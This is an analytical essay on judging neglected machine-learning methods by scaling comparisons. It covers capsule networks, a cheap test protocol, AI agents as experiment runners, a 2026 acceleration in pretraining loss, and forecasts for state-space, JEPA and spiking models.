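People who compare two methods usually know one much better, and they unintentionally tune it better. Copying the published settings for the other method doesn't solve this. The standard recipe for LSTMs includes dropout because people used to train them on small datasets. When Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM on plentiful web text, it reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without. After the irreducible loss is subtracted, dropout raised the loss by 15%, which is more than the whole deficit in the example above. A bad setting also changes the slope of the line if it affects small and large models unequally.

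Testing a method's parts separately can mislead too. The team measured the gain from each improvement by removing it alone from a modern transformer. Multiplying these gains gave a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the complete transformer's measured advantage was 7.9-fold. A component may work badly in a system built around its replacement, so researchers should test each method as a whole, with the settings that suit it.

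A range of sizes that is too narrow or too low can also give the wrong slope. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law for language models. It implied that for each tenfold increase in compute, the model should be about 5.4 times larger and the training data only 1.9 times larger. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in 2022 that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Other researchers later traced Kaplan's result to the small size of the models, a warm-up phase of the same length in every run, and a parameter count that left out the table of numbers representing each token. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following Kaplan's advice wastes almost no compute at $10^{19}$ FLOP but nearly three quarters of it at 2023 budgets, so nobody could have noticed the mistake from runs near $10^{19}$ FLOP.

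Token tables complicate the LSTM comparison as well. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the table takes up about 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, but less than half of the largest transformer's. The gap between the exponents might be different in models big enough for the table to be negligible.

Too little data causes a different error, because larger models then overfit. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) describes networks of increasing width trained on 50,000 small images in 100 categories. The largest had 396 parameters per image, and the team acknowledges that the results for its largest networks partly reflect overfitting. On such a dataset, a method that overfits less will seem to scale better, whether or not it would with enough data.

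The same team fitted its curves to the error rate, while most researchers fit the loss, and exponents for the two are not comparable. Loss is usually the better choice, because a benchmark score can stay flat while a system improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of a system's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a test that is much too hard or too easy can hide a large difference in ability. GPT and GPT-2, two early language models, would both score 0% on a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much the better model. A neglected method may likewise improve steadily for a long time on the flat part of the curve without its score changing.

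### Slow code and capsule networks

Code poorly suited to the hardware can make a method look worse than it is. The best-documented recent example is the capsule network, a design for computer vision that Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017. A capsule outputs a list of numbers, or vector, instead of the single number that an ordinary unit outputs. The vector's length represents the probability that a particular object or part is in the image, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and angle.

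A procedure called routing decides which capsules feed which. Each capsule $i$ makes a prediction $\hat{u}_{ij}$ of what capsule $j$ in the next layer should output. The program averages the predictions for $j$ to get a provisional output $v_j$, then gives more weight to the predictions that agree with it, by updating a score for each connection:

$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{u}_{ij} \cdot v_j$$

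The idea was that the capsules detecting a nose and a mouth would both send their output to a face capsule only if their predictions of the face's position matched. The network repeats this comparison a few times for every image.

Hooker took her point that capsule networks run poorly on GPUs from Barham and Isard's *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). Barham and Isard explain that the capsule operations did not match any of the few operations that programmers had heavily optimised for those chips. Some tools generate fast code automatically, but in a test on an ordinary convolution, an hour's search produced code eight times slower than it could have been. The easiest and fastest solution was to build the capsule operations out of standard ones, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

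The effect on a comparison depends on what the forecaster plots. Suppose that one method's code runs eight times slower than it should and that its exponent is 0.093. In the same running time it gets an eighth of the compute, and its reducible loss is higher by a factor of

$$8^{0.093} \approx 1.21$$

That is a 21% penalty for bad code alone. The penalty disappears if the forecaster plots loss against FLOP instead of hours, but slow code still makes large runs more expensive, which tends to narrow the range of sizes tested. A programmer can find out with fairly little work how much of the slowness is fixable. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018), a Princeton course project, made capsule networks train 2.2 times faster by generating specialized code for the unusual layers.

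Capsule networks also had a problem that better code could not fix. They did very well on handwritten digits, but in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) report that the best capsule design reached only 60% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and transformers. The researchers also cite a 2019 finding that adding layers to several kinds of capsule network did not improve accuracy. So there was evidence of a roughly flat slope in the same year as Barham and Isard's complaint.

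To find out why, Mitterreiter and colleagues tested 121 versions of the design. In one network, with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, only about six in the fourth layer were still active after training. The rest received derivatives too small to learn from, much as in the deep networks of the 1990s. The routing had also become nearly fixed. A typical capsule in the second or third layer sent its output to fewer than two of the 16 capsules above it, whatever the image showed. The network still read distorted digits with 99.2% accuracy, so a good score on that task did not show that routing worked as intended.

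Other claims for capsule networks have weakened under fairer comparison. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) examined the components that distinguish the two designs and rejected the widespread belief that capsule networks handle altered images better. *Are Capsule Networks Texture or Shape Biased?* found that capsule networks did not consistently rely on shape more than convolutional networks did, although people had expected this from their design.

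Research on capsule networks continues on a small scale. *MSPCaps* (2025) presents networks with between 344,300 and 10.9 million parameters, the largest less than a fifth the size of AlexNet. Other researchers have built hardware to fit the method. *FastCaps* (2025) simplifies the routing and runs it on a reconfigurable chip, and *CapsBeam* (2025) does the same for a network that forms ultrasound images. Part of the idea may survive in transformers, since the survey *Object-centric Learning with Capsule Networks* describes similarities between routing and the way a transformer relates tokens to one another. But someone who had attributed all of the method's problems to hardware in 2019 and paid for a special chip would probably have been disappointed.

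### A test protocol

A first test of a neglected method can be cheap. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. That would cost less than \$900 even at the \$1.50 an hour that Brown and Fogelson assume for the much faster H100. A sensible limit for a comparison of this size, allowing for failed early attempts, is about \$5,000 of computing and two months of one engineer's time. AI agents can do some of the tuning and coding. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents asked to speed up the training of a small language model found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, so a modest budget buys most of the improvement they can currently find.

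1. Choose the opponent, the dataset, the budget and the stopping rule before the first run, and write them down. The opponent should be today's standard method. Transformers that look ever more impressive beside an LSTM may be making no progress relative to other transformers.
2. Use a dataset large enough that the biggest model does not overfit, and measure loss on examples kept out of training.
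3. Give both methods the same number of tuning runs at several sizes. If possible, let someone who believes in each method choose its settings.
4. Train at least five sizes of each, covering at least a hundredfold range of compute, and repeat the smallest and largest with different random starting weights to see how much the loss varies by chance.
5. Fit the lines without the largest runs and use them to predict those runs. If the predictions miss by more than the chance variation, don't extrapolate.
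6. Plot loss against FLOP. Report running time separately, with a programmer's estimate of how much faster the code could be.
7. Calculate the crossover at both ends of the error range for $\delta$. If the lower end is below zero and the upper end is promising, pay for one more size, with ten times the compute, and fit again.

The result that should end the effort comes from the optimistic end of the range. If the method starts behind by a fraction $d$, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in exponent that the data allow, the earliest plausible crossover is

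$$C_{\text{best}} = C_0\,(1+d)^{1/\delta_{\max}}$$

If $\delta_{\max}$ is zero or less, testing should stop until somebody has found and repaired a specific fault, as Jarrett's group did with rectification, and the test should then be run again. Testing should also stop if nobody likely to use the method could afford $C_{\text{best}}$ within the period of the forecast. In that case the method may only be premature, and the price of compute can be used to set a date for looking at it again.

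## Judging three methods outside the mainstream in 2026

A forecaster applying the convolutional case to 2026 has to allow for changed conditions. Computing is now so cheap that, at the rental price and efficiency Brown and Fogelson assume, a single H100 chip could do all the arithmetic of AlexNet's training in about 20 minutes, for about 50 cents. Free software now calculates the derivatives that put engineers off convolutional networks before 2003. Money is also easier to find. CIFAR spent about \$1 million a year on its neural network programme, while a company LeCun founded to pursue an unfashionable alternative to language models raised about \$1 billion in March 2026.

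But the standard method has become much harder to match. In 1998, LeNet-5 competed with programs that one person could run on a workstation. A challenger to the transformer today must compete with models that were trained with around $10^{26}$ FLOP, about 200 million times AlexNet's total, and that benefit from years of shared experience in tuning them.

Hardware is also more concentrated on one kind of computation now. In 1998, support vector machines and convolutional networks ran on the same general-purpose processors, which were designed for neither. Today's AI chips are built around multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers). On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Google DeepMind engineers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg describe a loop in which methods that suit existing chips come to dominate, and companies then build still more specialised chips for them. Researchers respond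 by rewriting their problems as chains of matrix multiplications.

The two engineers also give reasons not to worry. If everyone uses one kind of machine, ideas compete on fairly equal terms, and each improvement to the machine helps everyone. They prefer a middle course in which chipmakers add flexibility to successful chips, as Nvidia did when it opened its graphics processors to other programs. Their argument that good methods are being shut out is plausible, but they have no count of such methods, and counting them would be hard. Their post suggests that a forecaster could start by quickly checking whether someone can rewrite a neglected method as matrix multiplications without losing what makes it attractive.

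### AI systems as testers of research ideas

The largest difference from 1998 may be that AI systems can now run experiments themselves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well they choose which experiments to run. One model acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code, trains the network and reports the results. The researcher then decides what to try next, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours on one H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and modelling human preferences.

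For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same rules, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline. The main measure is a compute multiplier:

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{compute the expert needed to reach a given score}}{\text{compute the model needed to reach the same score}}$$

If an expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and a model reached the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost \$282 on average, while the experts' runs cost \$9,123, including their pay. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

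The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly. Measured by final score alone, the leading models' performance has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models mainly reach a good answer sooner. That is still useful for testing neglected methods, because the \$5,000 suggested earlier for a first comparison would pay for about 17 runs of this kind.

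Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' final entries by originality. Some only tuned a known recipe, some combined published parts, and some changed a part. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Of the human experts' entries, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% contained a changed part, so the experts invented nothing either. The models' results are therefore not strong evidence that they cannot invent, since forty hours on one chip may be a poor setting for invention.

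Neglected methods may not need much invention, though. Rectification and $\max(0, x)$ already existed when researchers discovered how they could help convolutional networks, and the models are best at combining published parts. They are worse at judging whether a small gain is real. In their first experiment, the strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance, and they later ignored gains smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with different random starting weights. An agent's comparison of two scaling exponents should therefore include these repeats.

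The tasks also came with a fast and reliable score, whereas people working on a neglected method often disagree about what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that drop could be chance, but it is in the expected direction.

TasteVal does not cover the separate skill of choosing which method deserves a test. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments and rank them. A program then tried all 415 proposals, and three other models judged the results. These judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also non-obvious and a real step beyond the original paper. The models' first choices beat a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they beat the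 experiment the model had written down first. If each experiment takes few resources, it makes sense to run many and give the ranking little weight.

In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six AI models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025. The team then checked how closely the proposals matched papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching ideas. They often found the right tasks and general methods but seldom the specific approach.

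This is a reasonable test of whether a model can keep up with a field, but it could reward the wrong thing when the goal is to find neglected methods, because a model that agrees closely with the community would also miss what the community misses. For example, a program that perfectly predicted the vision papers of 2005 would have proposed support vector machines and hand-designed features.

### What caused the fall in pretraining loss

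In November 2026 OpenAI published unusually direct evidence of how fast the mainstream is moving. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training teaches it to solve problems or follow instructions. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$th token that actually comes next, its loss over $N$ tokens is

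$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. In the nine months to November, the fitted line fell as far as it would have in more than five years at the old rate. By the method that AI Impacts applied to AlexNet, that is roughly four and a half years ahead of trend. AlexNet's own jump was about the same size, but this one was spread over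 several models.

A plot of loss against date cannot show whether a neglected idea came back, because it does not separate the effect of a new method from that of a larger training run or better data. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would love to see the same plot against training FLOP, which would be a first step towards separating them. If the recent models lay on the old line, greater compute would explain their losses. If they lay below it, the methods or data would have improved.

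On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a plain explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company then fixed its problems and trained several larger models in quick succession, ordinary research and delayed scaling would produce such a bend. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, only that other explanations should have to beat it, which is a good rule for anyone tempted to credit a forgotten method.

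The measurement may exaggerate the bend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the models did not all split text into tokens the same way, that the test sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this. He also points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from other stages of training. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, but Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling law and is now the company's chief science officer, warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss captures nothing a model learns from reinforcement learning.

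For earlier years, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure the contributions of data and models directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, with different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, taking one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less in large models, and that many changes to the model were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, which small runs cannot show. All their recipes used transformers, so the study provides little evidence about whether a different kind of network would have done better. Its period also ends before the 2026 acceleration.

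### The delays that cheap experiments shorten

Easier experimentation mostly helps with overlooked methods. An AI agent can write the missing code, try hundreds of learning rates, and combine a method with techniques its inventors didn't know. In a field of 20 people, that work might otherwise not get done for years. It also makes it harder to argue that a method lost only because nobody tuned it properly.

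They do much less for a premature method. Hooker's estimate of two to three years for a new chip includes manufacturing, which software cannot do. Robots have to collect data by moving things in the real world. And some methods show their value only at large scale, whereas forty hours on an H100 provides about $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, less than a millionth of a frontier training run.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that better research labour seems to have sped up AI progress about twofold without yet running short of compute for experiments. That shortage could still come later, and much progress may depend on algorithms that emerge only at new scales. The function $\max(0, x)$ is a small example from the history of convolutional networks, because it brought little benefit in a network of 1989 size. If researchers treat negative results at small scale as final,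 thousands of small tests can therefore make them less likely to adopt a method than if they had neglected it.

Five questions are useful for judging each of the three methods below: which ingredient is missing, what signs of promise exist, how the method performs at equal compute, what hardware it needs, and what result should change the forecast. The measurements come from the named studies, but the forecasts are judgements, because nobody has counted how often methods like these succeed.

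### Recurrent and state-space language models

A recurrent language model, such as an LSTM, keeps what it has read in a summary of fixed size, called its state. In a state-space model, the best-known recent kind, each token $x_t$ changes the state $h_t$ in a simple way, and the model's output $y_t$ is a reading of the state:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, the matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current token, so the model can retain a name and discard a comma. Each update is linear in the old state, so a program can combine many steps into one and train on a whole text in parallel, which an LSTM cannot do.

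Recurrent models are attractive because they need less memory for long texts. A transformer stores numbers for every token it has read. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, these take up 131 kilobytes per token at the usual precision, or almost 17 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. A recurrent model's state stays the same size however long the text is.

These models once lacked a form that suited GPUs. Dao and Gu largely supplied it in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which rewrites the state update as matrix multiplications. What purely recurrent models still lack is exact recall. To copy a text of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, the state must be able to tell apart all $V^n$ possible texts, so a state of $b$ bits is enough only if

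$$n \log_2 V \le b$$

Beyond that length some texts must become indistinguishable, and in practice models have trouble at much shorter lengths. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia saw this when they trained models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens for *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. Pure Mamba models matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse when they had to look up a number in a phone book supplied in the prompt. A mixed model beat the pure transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, even though only 7% of its layers used attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back at earlier tokens.

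*Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provides one of the cleanest later comparisons. It compares a full-attention model with a mixed model that has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Both were trained with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens, and each had 48 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for any one token.

| Test | Full attention | Mixed model |
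|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| RULER (finding and using facts in 128,000 tokens) | 81.3 | 84.3 |

The mixed model also needed up to 75% less memory for past tokens and produced text up to about six times as fast at a length of a million tokens. In smaller runs at matched compute, full attention needed about 1.16 times as much training compute to reach the same loss. The scaling exponents were practically equal, at 0.0536 for full attention and 0.0527 for the mixed design, so there is no sign in these figures that the training advantage grows with scale. The reason to adopt the design is that it needs less memory and runs faster after training, especially on long texts.

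That reason has been enough for several companies to adopt recurrent layers. Alibaba used a similar three-to-one mixture in Qwen3-Next in 2025, Nvidia built its Nemotron-H models mostly from Mamba layers, and IBM did the same with several of its Granite 4.0 models. The recurrent layer is no longer neglected as a component, but its return has been easy to miss because developers used it within transformers instead of replacing them.

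The main sceptical argument also comes from a company that tried the idea. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released a large mixed model in 2025 but returned to full attention for its successor, M2. Its engineers said that mixed models had looked just as good on ordinary benchmarks but showed weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. They also found the supporting software immature. The benchmark results are a warning against relying on average loss. If 1% of tokens require exact recall, and a recurrent model's loss is 2 units higher on those tokens, its average loss rises by only 0.02, although users may notice every failure.

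The evidence for purely recurrent models is better than their reputation suggests. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues trained models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and found that a modernised LSTM scaled better than transformers, with an advantage that widened for longer texts. Gundlach and his co-authors found something quite different for the classic LSTM. But Beck's team includes the inventors of the xLSTM, and it compared losses, the measure on which weak recall is hardest to see.

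Mixed models will very probably remain in wide use. By December 2028, most new families of large open-weight models will more likely than not contain some recurrent or similar fixed-memory layers. This forecast covers open-weight models because their developers publish the designs. It would look too high if several more developers followed MiniMax back to full attention. A model without attention is very unlikely to lead an independent general ranking by the same date. That forecast would be too pessimistic if an independent test showed such a model matching a transformer on exact recall in long texts across a hundredfold range of compute.

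### Joint-embedding predictive and energy-based models

A language model predicts the next token itself. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary of the missing part. LeCun set out the idea in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One network, the encoder, turns what the system can see, $x$, into a list of numbers, and turns the hidden part, $y$, into another. A predictor then tries to get from the first list to the second, and training reduces the distance between its guess and the truth:

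$$E(x, y) = \left\lVert \,\text{Pred}(\text{Enc}(x)) - \text{Enc}(y)\, \right\rVert^2$$

The model does not have to predict the position of every leaf on a tree, because the encoder can leave such details out. But the encoder can also leave out everything and give the same list for every input, in which case the distance is zero and the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and one way to prevent it is to force the lists to vary from one input to the next.

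The distance $E$ is an energy, a number that is low when two things fit together and high when they don't. Energy-based models find an answer by searching for the $y$ with the lowest energy. A robot can plan similarly by trying out sequences of actions inside the model and choosing the one whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal.

LeCun's group at Meta did this with *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a model with about 1.2 billion parameters that learned from more than a million hours of internet video. After additional training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. One comparison tested it against Cosmos, an Nvidia model that plans by generating video. V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80% of trials, taking 16 seconds to plan each action. Cosmos succeeded in none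 and took four minutes per action. The models differed in size and training data, and there were few trials, so the result is stronger evidence about planning speed than about which kind of model learns more from a given amount of compute.

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, December 2025) ran a better controlled test, comparing two ways of training a system to describe and classify videos with the same vision encoder and data. One system predicted the text token by token. The other predicted a summary of the text and had half as many trainable parameters.

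| Training examples seen | Predicting tokens | Predicting a summary |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| 15 million | 27.2% | 41.0% |

These rates show how often the right category was among the system's first five guesses. The two methods started almost level, and then the gap between them widened. Before 2012, a curve of this kind would have been the most informative evidence about convolutional networks. However, LeCun is one of the paper's authors, the whole system has only 1.6 billion parameters, and classifying by comparing summaries suits the method that did better. Like the NORB result of 2004, this result needs to be replicated by other researchers.

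Other scaling evidence is less encouraging. Increasing V-JEPA 2's training collection from 2 million to 22 million videos raised its average accuracy by only about one point. There is also no record for these models like the one OpenAI published. Each JEPA sets its own prediction target, so a lower loss may only mean that the target has become easier. Researchers have to compare models by their scores on later tasks, and those scores are noisier than the loss. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) may help, because it replaces various tricks for preventing collapse with one mathematical condition and reports that the loss then tracks performance on later tasks.

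Energy-based language models have a more direct scaling claim. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, report that error fell up to 35% faster with scale than in an ordinary transformer. Their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and each prediction takes several rounds of calculation because the model searches for its answer. A rough example shows how much that could matter. Assume that the exponent really is 35% larger, that the two methods start level after the same number of training steps, and that each step costs five times as much arithmetic. At equal compute, the energy-based model then catches up after

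$$5^{\,1.35/0.35} \approx 500$$

times more compute. That would be affordable from a small starting point, so someone can find out.

The programme has the money and hardware it needs. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) to build models of this kind, and these networks consist mostly of transformer layers, which run well on GPUs. The programme lacks recorded robot actions on the scale of internet text and, above all, a public contest that strong rivals also enter. Its leader is able and persistent and was right before, but persistence is still a weak sign that a method will work, as it was in the 1990s.

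Sceptics reply that models trained to generate text or video may learn the same things. Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) that Veo 3, a video generator, could solve many visual problems it had not been trained to solve. OpenAI's loss record also counts against the expectation that progress in next-token prediction would be running out by now, whatever caused the acceleration.

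JEPA-style models have a somewhat less than even chance of leading an independent comparison of robot planning or video prediction by December 2028. They are very unlikely to replace next-token prediction as the main way to train general-purpose models by the end of 2030. The most useful evidence would come from an unconnected group repeating the VL-JEPA comparison at several model sizes, over a hundredfold range of compute. If JEPA's lead kept growing with compute, that would justify a much higher estimate. If AMI Labs has published no competitive result on a test run by others by the end of 2028, lack of money will not be a good explanation.

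### Spiking networks on neuromorphic chips

The units in a spiking network send brief pulses, as nerve cells do, instead of numbers. Each unit adds up incoming pulses over time while its total slowly leaks away:

$$v_t = \lambda v_{t-1} + \sum_i w_i s_{i,t}$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is 1 if input $i$ sends a pulse at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a number below 1. When $v_t$ passes a threshold, the unit sends a pulse and resets. Because a pulse is always 1, the chip can add the weight without multiplying, and a silent unit requires hardly any computation. Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, place memory next to many small processors so that only the active parts use much energy.

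Spiking neural networks are awkward to train. Each unit either fires or doesn't, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on its output, and backpropagation gets a derivative of zero. Researchers get round this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope during the backward pass. This works, but the network must also run for several time steps per input, which makes training on GPUs slow.

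The energy saving depends on how busy the network is. Suppose it runs for $T$ steps, a share $r$ of the units fire at each step, and handling a pulse costs $e_{\text{pulse}}$ where an ordinary network would spend $e_{\text{mult}}$ on a multiplication and an addition. Spiking saves energy only if

$$T\, r < \frac{e_{\text{mult}}}{e_{\text{pulse}}}$$

A widely used estimate for an older generation of chips is that multiplying and adding 32-bit numbers takes 4.6 picojoules and adding alone takes 0.9, so the limit is about 5. But a chip also has to fetch the weight from memory, which often takes more energy than the arithmetic, and about the same amount whether the chip multiplies or only adds. The limit then drops towards 1. Yan, Bai and Wong (2024) base their sceptical case mainly on this in *Reconsidering the energy efficiency of spiking neural networks*. They calculated that one standard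 vision network running for six steps would save energy only if at least 93% of its units stayed silent at each step, which means $T\,r$ could be at most about 0.4.

The largest recent attempt to use spikes in language models is *SpikingBrain* (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, an already trained transformer with about 7 billion parameters, replaced its attention with mechanisms that need less computation, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. The converted model scored 65.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 74.2 for the original. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 70.9 compared with 72.8. Because the converted model inherited most of its knowledge from the original, these scores don't show how well a spiking language model would learn from scratch.

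SpikingBrain's most quoted result is that it began answering more than 100 times sooner when given a 4-million-token text. That gain comes mainly from attention that needs less computation, which any recurrent model could share. The system ran on GPUs, where spikes bring little benefit. Its neurons were silent about 69% of the time, well short of the 93% in the sceptics' example, though the two designs differ too much for an exact comparison.

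Results on neuromorphic hardware involve much smaller models. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 370 million parameters adapted to Intel's chip. It reports up to three times the speed of transformers on a small GPU, with about half the energy. The model was recurrent and avoided matrix multiplication, so these gains may come more from the recurrent design and the chip than from spikes. Other hardware aims for the same savings without spikes. Computer Architecture Today mentions Stella Nera, which replaces multiplications with table look-ups and additions.

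Spiking networks are the only one of the three methods for which the hardware lottery is still a serious explanation. GPUs don't save computation when neurons are silent, and the chips that do are scarce and mostly suited to running trained networks, much like the ANNA chip of the early 1990s. But no comparison at matched compute has shown a spiking network's error falling faster than an ordinary network's, and better chips would not change that. Capsule networks also had both problems, and better code solved only the hardware one. AI agents could cheaply improve the training methods for spiking networks and measure how fast their error falls on GPUs, plotting loss against arithmetic operations instead of hours, but they cannot shorten the wait for a large neuromorphic chip.

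A spiking language model is very unlikely to match the best ordinary model of its size by December 2029. Commercial use in small battery-powered devices, such as sensors that must listen or watch all day, is considerably more likely, enough to justify modest funding. The deciding measurement would be the electricity a whole device draws, compared with a well-compressed ordinary network on the best ordinary chip at the same accuracy. A tenfold saving on a task that customers pay for would make a strong case for larger chips. For general-purpose AI, a forecaster should first look for evidence of a steeper scaling curve, which would cost a few thousand dollars on existing GPUs.
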